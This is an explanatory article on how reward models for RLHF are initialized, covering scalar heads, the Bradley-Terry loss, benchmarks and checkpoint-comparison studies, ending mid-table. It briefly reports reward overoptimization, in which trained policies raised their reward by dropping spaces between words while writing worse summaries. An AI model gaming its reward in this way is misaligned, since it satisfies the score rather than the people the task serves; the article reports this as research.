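# Initializing Reward Models and Preference-Model Pretraining

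## What a reward model is and where its starting weights come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), which doesn't by itself make its answers useful. Usefulness is hard to write as a formula, but picking the better of two answers is fairly easy. Developers therefore collect such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. It can score far more new answers than any team of people could read. The language model that writes the answers and is updated using the scores is called the policy.

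Developers almost never train a reward model from scratch. They take a checkpoint, a set of weights saved during a language model's training, and alter it. The checkpoint they choose is the reward model's initialization.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most later work follows the sequence that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict the next token. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model.

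Next, the contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs (each with one prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. In the last step, the SFT model became the policy. It answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

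The policy does not chase the score alone. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who rebuilt an earlier OpenAI summarization project in the open, give the full quantity that the policy maximizes:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\left[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{SFT}(y|x)\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model learned from a certain kind of answer, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different.

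Both teams also used the finished reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value function, which estimates an answer's final score while the policy is still writing it. The reward model's initialization can therefore affect the policy through both the reward and the value function.

### How a language model becomes a scorer

A language model such as GPT-3 or Llama reads text from left to right and represents each position as a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates through a stack of layers. A final layer, the unembedding, turns the last hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers discard the unembedding and put in its place a linear layer with a single output, usually called the scalar head. In *CRISP* (2026), where researchers built reward models from Qwen3 models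 of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{last} + b$$

with $\mathbf{h}_{last}$ the hidden state at the last real token of the answer, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ the weights and bias of the new head.

The last token is the natural place to read the score, because only its hidden state can depend on the whole answer. The same layer also produces a number at every other position, but training does not use those numbers. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a summary's first token gets −4.87 and its end-of-text token gets 0.65, so the summary's score is 0.65. A summary without an end-of-text token has no meaningful score, so their PPO code assigns it a fixed −1.

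The reward model inherits every weight below the head, and the head starts from random numbers. In an 8-billion-parameter model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the head has 4,097 parameters. The unembedding it replaces makes up a large share of a very small model's parameters. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), a 70-million-parameter SFT model shrank to 44 million parameters when the scalar head replaced its unembedding. Researchers who study the inside of language models often use the unembedding to translate a hidden state into likely next words, which a scalar head can't do. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) rebuilds such interpretability tools around the single score.

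Training on comparisons moves the model away from its inherited weights. In *CRISP*, the whole network trains along with the head. Other teams change less. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, replaces the SFT model's output layer with a scalar head and trains the head together with a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the large inherited ones. How far the model moves in either case is an empirical question.

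### The Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair does not contain a target score. Nobody tells the reward model that an answer deserves a 7. The pair only records which answer a labeler chose, so the training loss has to turn two scores into a prediction about that choice. The standard way comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 to $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, writing each strength as $e^{r}$ makes the probability a function of the difference between the scores:

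$$P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

The subscripts stand for the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.449, so the implied probability that a labeler prefers the chosen answer is 1/1.449, or about 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, which is roughly the loss of an untrained head.

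The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is the probability the model gives to the preferred response, minus one. This is −0.31 for the pair that the model ordered correctly and −0.69 for the reversed pair. Pairs that the model orders correctly with high confidence therefore contribute very little to the weight updates, while pairs that it orders wrongly contribute the most.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A raw score therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, add a constant to the finished model's scores so that human-written reference answers average zero before reinforcement learning begins.

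### The checkpoints a developer can start from

Modern language models pass through several stages, and each leaves a checkpoint that could become a reward model. The Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate models for Tulu 3, which makes it a convenient example. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, use the 8-billion-parameter version and list its stages:

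- The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, has seen a very large amount of text and has had no training as an assistant.
- The SFT model has also trained on example conversations.
- The next checkpoint follows direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.
- The final checkpoint follows reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem.

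A model that has finished this post-training is called a chat model or an instruct model. Developers can make many chat models from one base model by post-training it differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Nous Research's Hermes 3 and Tulu 3 all started from the same Llama base model.

Developers traditionally start the reward model from the SFT model, partly because no later checkpoint exists in the first round of RLHF. They need a reward model to produce one. The policy trained in that round can then be the starting point for the next reward model. Developers who build on published models can start from any available chat model. According to Ahrabian and colleagues, by December 2024 half of the top 30 entries on the main public leaderboard for reward models were built on Llama 3 models.

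Starting from a later checkpoint adds a complication because a DPO checkpoint has already trained on preference pairs, sometimes the same ones a developer then uses for the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on the same preference data used to train Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint, so a reward model started from that checkpoint trains on those pairs a second time.

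### How researchers score reward models

The basic measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%, and the upper limit is usually well below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. On test sets like these, a gain of two points may be a large part of the possible improvement.

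Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tried to get around the ceiling with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The pairs fall into four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat with deliberately misleading answers, safety, and reasoning. Almost half of the pairs test reasoning, and more than two thirds of those are code. The ordinary chat category barely separates models, since all 40 that Ahrabian and colleagues tested scored between 90% and 95% on it, so most of the variation in RewardBench averages comes from the other three categories.

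RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is harder than the first version. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, and scores from the two benchmarks can't be compared directly. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. On prompts with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right answers.

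Malik and colleagues also describe two other benchmarks. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to test whether a reward model can be swayed by polish. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part built from human votes on the Chatbot Arena website and another from correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests, including the MATH problem set. Across 17 of their own reward models, scores on these benchmarks and the two RewardBenches correlated at 0.89 or higher. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the 17 include models deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which any reasonable benchmark would rank last.

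Best-of-N evaluation is closer to how reward models are used. A fixed language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a grader marks only the highest-scoring one. No policy is trained, so the result depends on the reward model's ability to choose. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because a strong one gets most of them right and the choice then makes little difference. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

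### Why accuracy does not guarantee a better policy

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used those 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before any reinforcement learning. Four of the runs illustrate the difference. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

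| Reward model's starting checkpoint and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two preference datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, same two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, one dataset, high learning rate, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The most accurate reward model was also the best at choosing among responses, but training against it left the policy about where it began. A reward model 23 points less accurate improved the same policy by six points. Among the nine reasonable reward models that came from the Tulu line and were trained on matching prompts, accuracy ranged from about 50 to about 69, yet the policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Only the very poor reward models visibly harmed the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute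 the failure of the Llama-based models to their not descending from the same checkpoint as the policy. This result is a reason for caution rather than an established rule, because it rests on three such reward models, all started from one Llama checkpoint and paired with one 8-billion-parameter policy.

There are also reasons to expect a gap between benchmark accuracy and policy quality whatever the lineage. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore push a policy quite differently if one separates good answers from bad by 0.1 and the other by 5. A benchmark's answers are also fixed, whereas a policy's answers change during training and can drift toward text that the reward model scores highly for no good reason. Researchers call it overoptimization when higher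 scores start to mean worse answers. Huang and colleagues saw this in two runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy. The policies reached higher reward than the other runs by omitting the spaces between words, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

A study of initialization can therefore report a better benchmark score, a better best-of-N result or a better policy, and these are separate findings. A developer needs evidence on which checkpoint to start from, whether it must come from the same pretrained model as the policy, whether to add preference-model pretraining, and how large the reward model should be. Preference-model pretraining is an extra stage, before training on the human-labelled pairs, that uses millions of cheap comparisons taken from web forums. One argument about size is that the reward model should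 have at least the knowledge its policy has.

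## What developers have reported about their own reward models

Several teams that built assistants with RLHF have published the starting checkpoint and size they chose for their reward models. Each paper shows that one recipe, with its own data and budget, produced a useful policy. Few show that another recipe would have done worse, because the teams rarely trained the alternative. Comparing results across teams doesn't show which recipe is better either, because the systems differ in data, size and training method all at once.

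Five papers from 2020 to 2023 give enough detail to compare. OpenAI published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on the summarization project that Huang and colleagues later rebuilt, and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant built at Anthropic. *Llama 2* (2023) gives Meta's recipe, and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives Alibaba's. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters, and PMP for preference-model pretraining.

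| System | Policy size | Reward model's starting checkpoint | Reward model size | PMP stage | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 1.3B, 6.7B | SFT model | Same as policy | No | None alongside the recipe |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tests | 6B for every policy | No | Checkpoint: "historical reasons". Size: stability and compute |
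| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Seven sizes, 13M to 52B | Base model | 52B for every policy, or same as policy | Yes | Human comparisons are expensive |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 7B to 70B | Chat model | Several, up to 70B | None described; forum data mixed into training | Reward model should know what the policy knows |
| Qwen, 2023 | 14B in the human evaluation | Base model | Same as policy | Yes | A reward model needs pretraining before fine-tuning, as a language model does |

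### Why InstructGPT's reward model was so small

In the summarization, Anthropic and Qwen projects, each policy trained against a reward model at least as large as itself. InstructGPT instead used a single 6B reward model to score the answers of all three policies, the largest of which was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model, although they report that 175B models could reach a lower validation loss, meaning better predictions of choices held out from training. Training at 175B was less stable, and that instability also causes problems for PPO's value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model.

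The other reason for using a 6B reward model was compute. PPO involves four models, as the Qwen report describes: the policy, a frozen reference copy for the drift penalty, the reward model and the value function. If all four have 175B parameters, the total is 700 billion. Using a 6B reward model and a 6B value function reduces the total to 362 billion, and the value function, which trains alongside the policy, takes far less compute to update. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that using one reward model throughout made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

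In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using a 6B reward model instead of a larger one led to "equally strong" policies, but it gave no figures for this comparison. Labelers preferred the finished 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, so a reward model much smaller than its policy can produce a large improvement. The published figures don't show whether a stable 175B reward model would have produced a larger one.

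Part of this reasoning depends on PPO. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. It needs no value function. A team using GRPO still needs the compute to run a large reward model, but it doesn't have to train a second model of the same size or need the reward model's weights to be a good starting point for another model.

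### The starting checkpoints

OpenAI's summarization team started both the reward model and the policy from the same SFT model. People preferred the resulting 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

The InstructGPT paper gives different starting checkpoints for the reward model in its main text and its appendix. According to the main text, the reward model started from the SFT model. According to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including ones for yes-or-no questions and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues chose this checkpoint "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

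That remark is the closest these accounts come to comparing starting checkpoints. It is one sentence without numbers, and it covers only checkpoints available in a first round of RLHF, not chat models. It does suggest that at 6B, on OpenAI's data, the choice among early checkpoints made little difference. An SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts may not have moved far from its base model, which would help explain the result.

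Anthropic's policies began as base models trained by context distillation, instead of the usual SFT, to behave as though a long prompt describing a helpful assistant were always present. The reward models skipped this step and went from the base model to PMP and then to human comparisons. This sequence follows *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper whose stated motive was that good human comparisons are scarce and expensive. The policy and its reward model therefore shared a base model but were trained differently afterward.

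Anthropic collected new comparisons and updated its models roughly once a week. Each new reward model could either continue from the previous week's weights or repeat the training recipe. Bai and colleagues retrained both the reward model and the policy each time, and they report that they didn't try continuous updating.

Meta started from chat checkpoints out of concern that a reward model with less knowledge than its policy could end up favoring made-up answers. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model might struggle when the two goals conflict. Like Anthropic, Meta had forum comparisons, over a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but it mixed public data with its own 1.4 million comparisons instead of training on the forum data in a separate stage. Meta had first used public datasets to get reward models working while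 annotators were still producing its own data. It kept the public data because it saw no harm from it and thought it might help the reward models generalize.

Alongside this recipe, *Llama 2* reports experiments that vary the mix of data, the loss, the amount of data and the size of the model. Meta judged them largely by accuracy because it held that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. In later PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, higher accuracy often didn't produce a better policy. This weakens Meta's assumption, but a result for one 8B policy doesn't refute it for a 70B one.

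### What the Qwen figures measure

The first Qwen report is unusual in giving the reward model's accuracy at two points, after PMP and after fine-tuning on Alibaba's own human comparisons. The reward model began as a pretrained Qwen model of the same size as the policy. The team tested it on seven sets of held-out comparisons, two of them the team's own.

| Test set | After PMP | After fine-tuning |
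|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers from models before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, answers including models after RLHF | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summarization | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| PRM800K (steps in mathematical solutions) | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Fine-tuning on Alibaba's human labels added 12 and 8 points of accuracy on the two Qwen sets. It barely changed accuracy on four of the five outside sets and lowered it by about 2.5 points on the fifth, one of Anthropic's. The Qwen team reads this as evidence that the PMP model generalizes well.

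That reading has two problems. The team does not report a reward model fine-tuned on the same data without PMP, so nobody can tell how much PMP added to the outside accuracy that a pretrained Qwen would have reached with fine-tuning alone. The team also describes the PMP data only as a vast set of comparisons, without naming the sources. If some of them came from the same sources as the test sets, the high scores on those sets would be partly due to the model having trained on similar data.

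Three annotators ranked the answers to each of 300 Chinese instructions. The 14B policy after RLHF clearly outperformed the SFT versions but remained behind GPT-4. This result supports the recipe as a whole, in which preference-model pretraining (PMP) was one of several parts.

### Short training and what it implies

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, Meta, and Alibaba's Qwen team all trained their reward models on human comparisons for a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes quickly worsened predictions on held-out comparisons, and Meta also reports overfitting from longer training. All four also used small learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba used peak values between 3 and 10 millionths. Anthropic used one hundredth of its language-model pretraining rate for human comparisons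 and one tenth for preference-model pretraining.

The teams trained in small steps, with one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. This also gives a model limited opportunity to lose what it started with, so much of a reward model's behavior plausibly comes from its initial checkpoint, though learning rates alone can't show how much.

### What developers disclose now

For reward models with published weights, the starting checkpoint is usually easy to find, because users need to know the model's architecture. Researchers who study several reward models tend to list their starting checkpoints. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), a study of how further fine-tuning affects a chat model's safety, lists them for the InternLM2 and Skywork families and for URM, which is built on a Skywork reward model. *SteerRM* (2026), a study of removing biases from reward models by editing their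 internal features, lists them for Tulu 3 and the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM).

| Published reward model | Size | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 reward model | 7B | InternLM2 SFT model |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 8B | Tulu 3 SFT model |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma version | 27B | Gemma 2 27B chat model |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama version | 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| GRM, Gemma version | 2B | Gemma 2 2B chat model |
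| URM | 8B | An earlier Skywork reward model |

InternLM2 and Tulu 3 started their reward models from SFT models their developers had trained themselves, as OpenAI did in 2020. Skywork-Reward and GRM started from chat models trained by other developers. A team training its own assistant knows which policy the reward model will score and can match it, whereas a team publishing a general-purpose reward model doesn't know who will use it or with which policy. The table therefore doesn't show that developers have come to prefer chat checkpoints when training reward models for their own policies. Tulu 3's row also doesn't describe how its published chat model was trained, because that model used DPO and reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, neither of which uses a learned reward model.

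A reward model can inherit a problem from its starting checkpoint, as URM's row shows. URM starts from version 0.1 of Skywork's 8B reward model and adds new output heads. Skywork later released version 0.2 after removing contaminated data from the training set (contamination usually means that test material has leaked into training). A reward model initialized from version 0.1 starts with weights shaped by that data, even if its own training set is clean.

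Some research groups have gone back to starting reward models from base models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes 1.8B and 7B reward models that start from pretrained InternLM2.5 models and go through an additional pretraining stage that differs from PMP. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, the researchers started each reward model from the same base model as its policy, except that they used a 14B model for the 3B policy's reward model. That reward model was almost five times as large as the policy it scored, the reverse of InstructGPT's arrangement.

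When a developer keeps its reward model in-house, outsiders depend on the technical report for details. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters from the Chinese company StepFun, which initialized its reward model from its own SFT model. Unlike the reward models in the first table, this one is generative. It compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer by writing text, whereas a standard reward model outputs a score from a scalar head.

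StepFun built its generative reward model by fine-tuning the SFT model on prompts written for the judging task, then training it by reinforcement learning on preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss. Another model, MetaRM, checks the generative reward model's reasoning and lowers the reward when a correct verdict rests on a faulty argument. An SFT model is a natural starting point because the reward model has to follow instructions and write an argument, and a base model has not been trained to do either.

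### Tasks that no longer need a reward model

StepFun's generative reward model, trained on preference pairs, supplies the reward for only part of the training. A rule-based program scores responses to logic problems, code tasks and precise instructions, and a verifier model checks answers in science and mathematics. For search tasks, a language model grades whether the answer contains the right entities. For long research reports, another language model marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The generative reward model covers the remaining tasks.

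According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used no reward model for the main training of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and code. It ran programs against test cases from the coding site LeetCode and checked mathematical answers against known solutions. Researchers who reproduced the method rewarded the model for putting the answer in the required format and for getting it right. At the end, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training to improve the model's language skills.

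*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book-length guide to this kind of training, explains why developers switch from learned reward models to programs that check answers. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Confident prose doesn't sway its score, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps that the policy can find. Developers also know exactly what a program rewards, which helps them work out why a training run went wrong. These advantages depend on a good check. Weak tests will pass wrong code, and developers usually can't write a check for open-ended helpfulness.

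The choice between rules and models for checking answers isn't fixed, even in mathematics. StepFun compared its verifier model with a standard program that parses the final answer and matches it against the reference. Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the verifier model did better by an average of 2.0%. The gain is modest and was measured on one internal model.

Some developers apply both a rule-based reward and a reward model to the same answer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8B model that a company trained for its own staff's requests. A program checked whether each answer met the explicit requirements of the prompt, and a reward model then scored its quality. An answer that passed the check still lost reward if its quality score fell below a threshold. To set the threshold for each prompt, the developers tried the scores of reference answers, of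 answers from the current SFT model and of answers from a much stronger 235B model. Thresholds based on the 235B model's answers gave the largest and most consistent gains on a Russian test of instruction following.

A mix like this changes what a reward model needs from its starting checkpoint. When a program or verifier has already checked a sum, the reward model doesn't need to be able to do it. Meta's worry about a reward model that knows less than its policy then applies mainly to questions without a checkable answer, such as advice, explanation and open-ended factual writing.

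## Experiments comparing base, fine-tuned and chat checkpoints

Developers' accounts rarely isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, but two research groups measured it directly in 2025. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models on a single dataset, and also from several checkpoints descended from one Llama model. Malik and colleagues compared a similar set of checkpoints on much more data while building RewardBench 2. Both groups got more accurate reward models from post-trained checkpoints than from the underlying base model. They disagree about which post-trained checkpoint is best, though less than it first appears.

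### Forty chat models on one small dataset

The 40 models came from ten publishers and ranged from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, the largest size that Ahrabian and colleagues could train on their hardware. The training data was HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators chose between pairs of answers and also rated each answer on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The choices give preference pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model trained on the ratings has one output per attribute and learns to match the ratings by minimizing squared error, which the researchers call regression. RewardBench needs a single score per answer, so they searched for the weighted sum of the attributes that ordered the most validation pairs correctly.

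A learning rate that works well for one model can work badly for another, so the team tried ten rates for every model under each loss. The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours in total. The team grouped the models into three sizes and compared the others in each group with Meta's Llama 3 model of that size, the default choice at the time. The table gives RewardBench averages.

| Size group | Loss | Llama starting model | Best starting model | Gain in points |
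|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6B and over | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |

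Ahrabian and colleagues summarize these results as gains of 3% to 14% over the default. The winners were all Google Gemma 2 or Alibaba Qwen2.5 models.

The 14-point figure needs some discounting because it compares a 2.6B Gemma with a 1.2B Llama, which are only loosely similar in size. Qwen2.5 1.5B is a closer match, and the gain there is 11 points. The Llama model's 55.6 is also barely better than the 50% that guessing would give. Fourteen of the 40 Bradley-Terry reward models scored below 60, including the one built on Falcon3 10B, the largest model in the study. Those runs mostly failed to learn the task, so their scores reflect how easily a model trains on a small set of pairs at least as much as how good a scorer it could become.

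Regression beat Bradley-Terry for 37 of the 40 starting models, often by 15 points or more. The researchers saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, so for the larger models, the regression results are probably a better guide to what a starting model can do. In those results, switching from Llama to another starting model gains three to five points, which is still worthwhile for changing one setting. But most developers have preference pairs and no attribute ratings, so they can't simply adopt regression.

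The researchers also checked RewardBench's labels, since every comparison depends on them. They took 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and asked three doctoral students to judge each one. The majority judgment matched the benchmark's label for 98% of the pairs.

### Checkpoints descended from one Llama base model

Gemma and Llama differ in more than post-training. To isolate the effect of post-training, Ahrabian and colleagues also trained reward models from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and five checkpoints made from it. Three are the Tulu 3 checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The other two are Meta's Instruct model and Hermes 3, which was trained with SFT and DPO. These figures use the regression method.

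| Starting checkpoint | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3 final | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

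The SFT checkpoint scores highest, at 84.2 against 72.9 for the base model. Ahrabian and colleagues report this 11.3-point gain as 15.5%, which is a relative figure. Their 14% for switching model families is in points, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. In relative terms, the gain from switching families, from 55.6 to 69.9, is about 26%.

About four fifths of the improvement came from safety, where SFT added 20 points, and hard chat, where it added 17. Reasoning rose by 6.7 points. Ordinary chat barely changed because the base model already scored near the maximum.

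After SFT, scores fell by 2.6 points with DPO and another 1.4 with the last stage. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8 to 80.1 to 78.5, slightly below the base model, and hard chat fell by about five points. Hermes 3 did even worse on reasoning, scoring five points below the base model. Post-training therefore improved average, safety and hard chat scores over the base model, but a developer who mainly cares about judging code or mathematics could get worse results from a heavily post-trained checkpoint.

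The same Tulu and Llama checkpoints rank differently under the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model from Llama Instruct scored 68.7, followed by those from Tulu SFT (62.1), the final Tulu model (58.8) and the DPO checkpoint (58.6). The base model and Hermes 3 were not among the 40 models, so they have no Bradley-Terry scores.

### The same question on 350,000 pairs

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, all with the Bradley-Terry loss, on two datasets, separately and together. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. For each combination of checkpoint and data, they report the best run over learning rates, numbers of passes through the data, and random seeds. The next table gives RewardBench 2 scores for the models trained on both datasets together.

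| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
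| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Every post-trained checkpoint beat its base model. Llama Instruct gained 7.9 points over the Llama base and Qwen Instruct gained 5.1 over the Qwen base, while the Tulu checkpoints gained between 3 and 4. The Qwen comparison matters because it shows a gain in a second model family, pretrained and post-trained by a different company.

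Roughly half of the two Instruct models' gains come from one domain, Ties, which contains the questions with several equally good answers. Ties has only 102 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average. Without it, the gain over the base model shrinks to 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen, and Qwen Instruct's narrow lead over Llama Instruct disappears. Ties scores also vary widely with the training data. The reward model from Qwen Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on the Tulu mix, 56.0 after the Skywork mix and 87.6 after both.

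Changing the training data changes some of the rankings.

| Starting checkpoint | Tulu mix only | Skywork mix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B final | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

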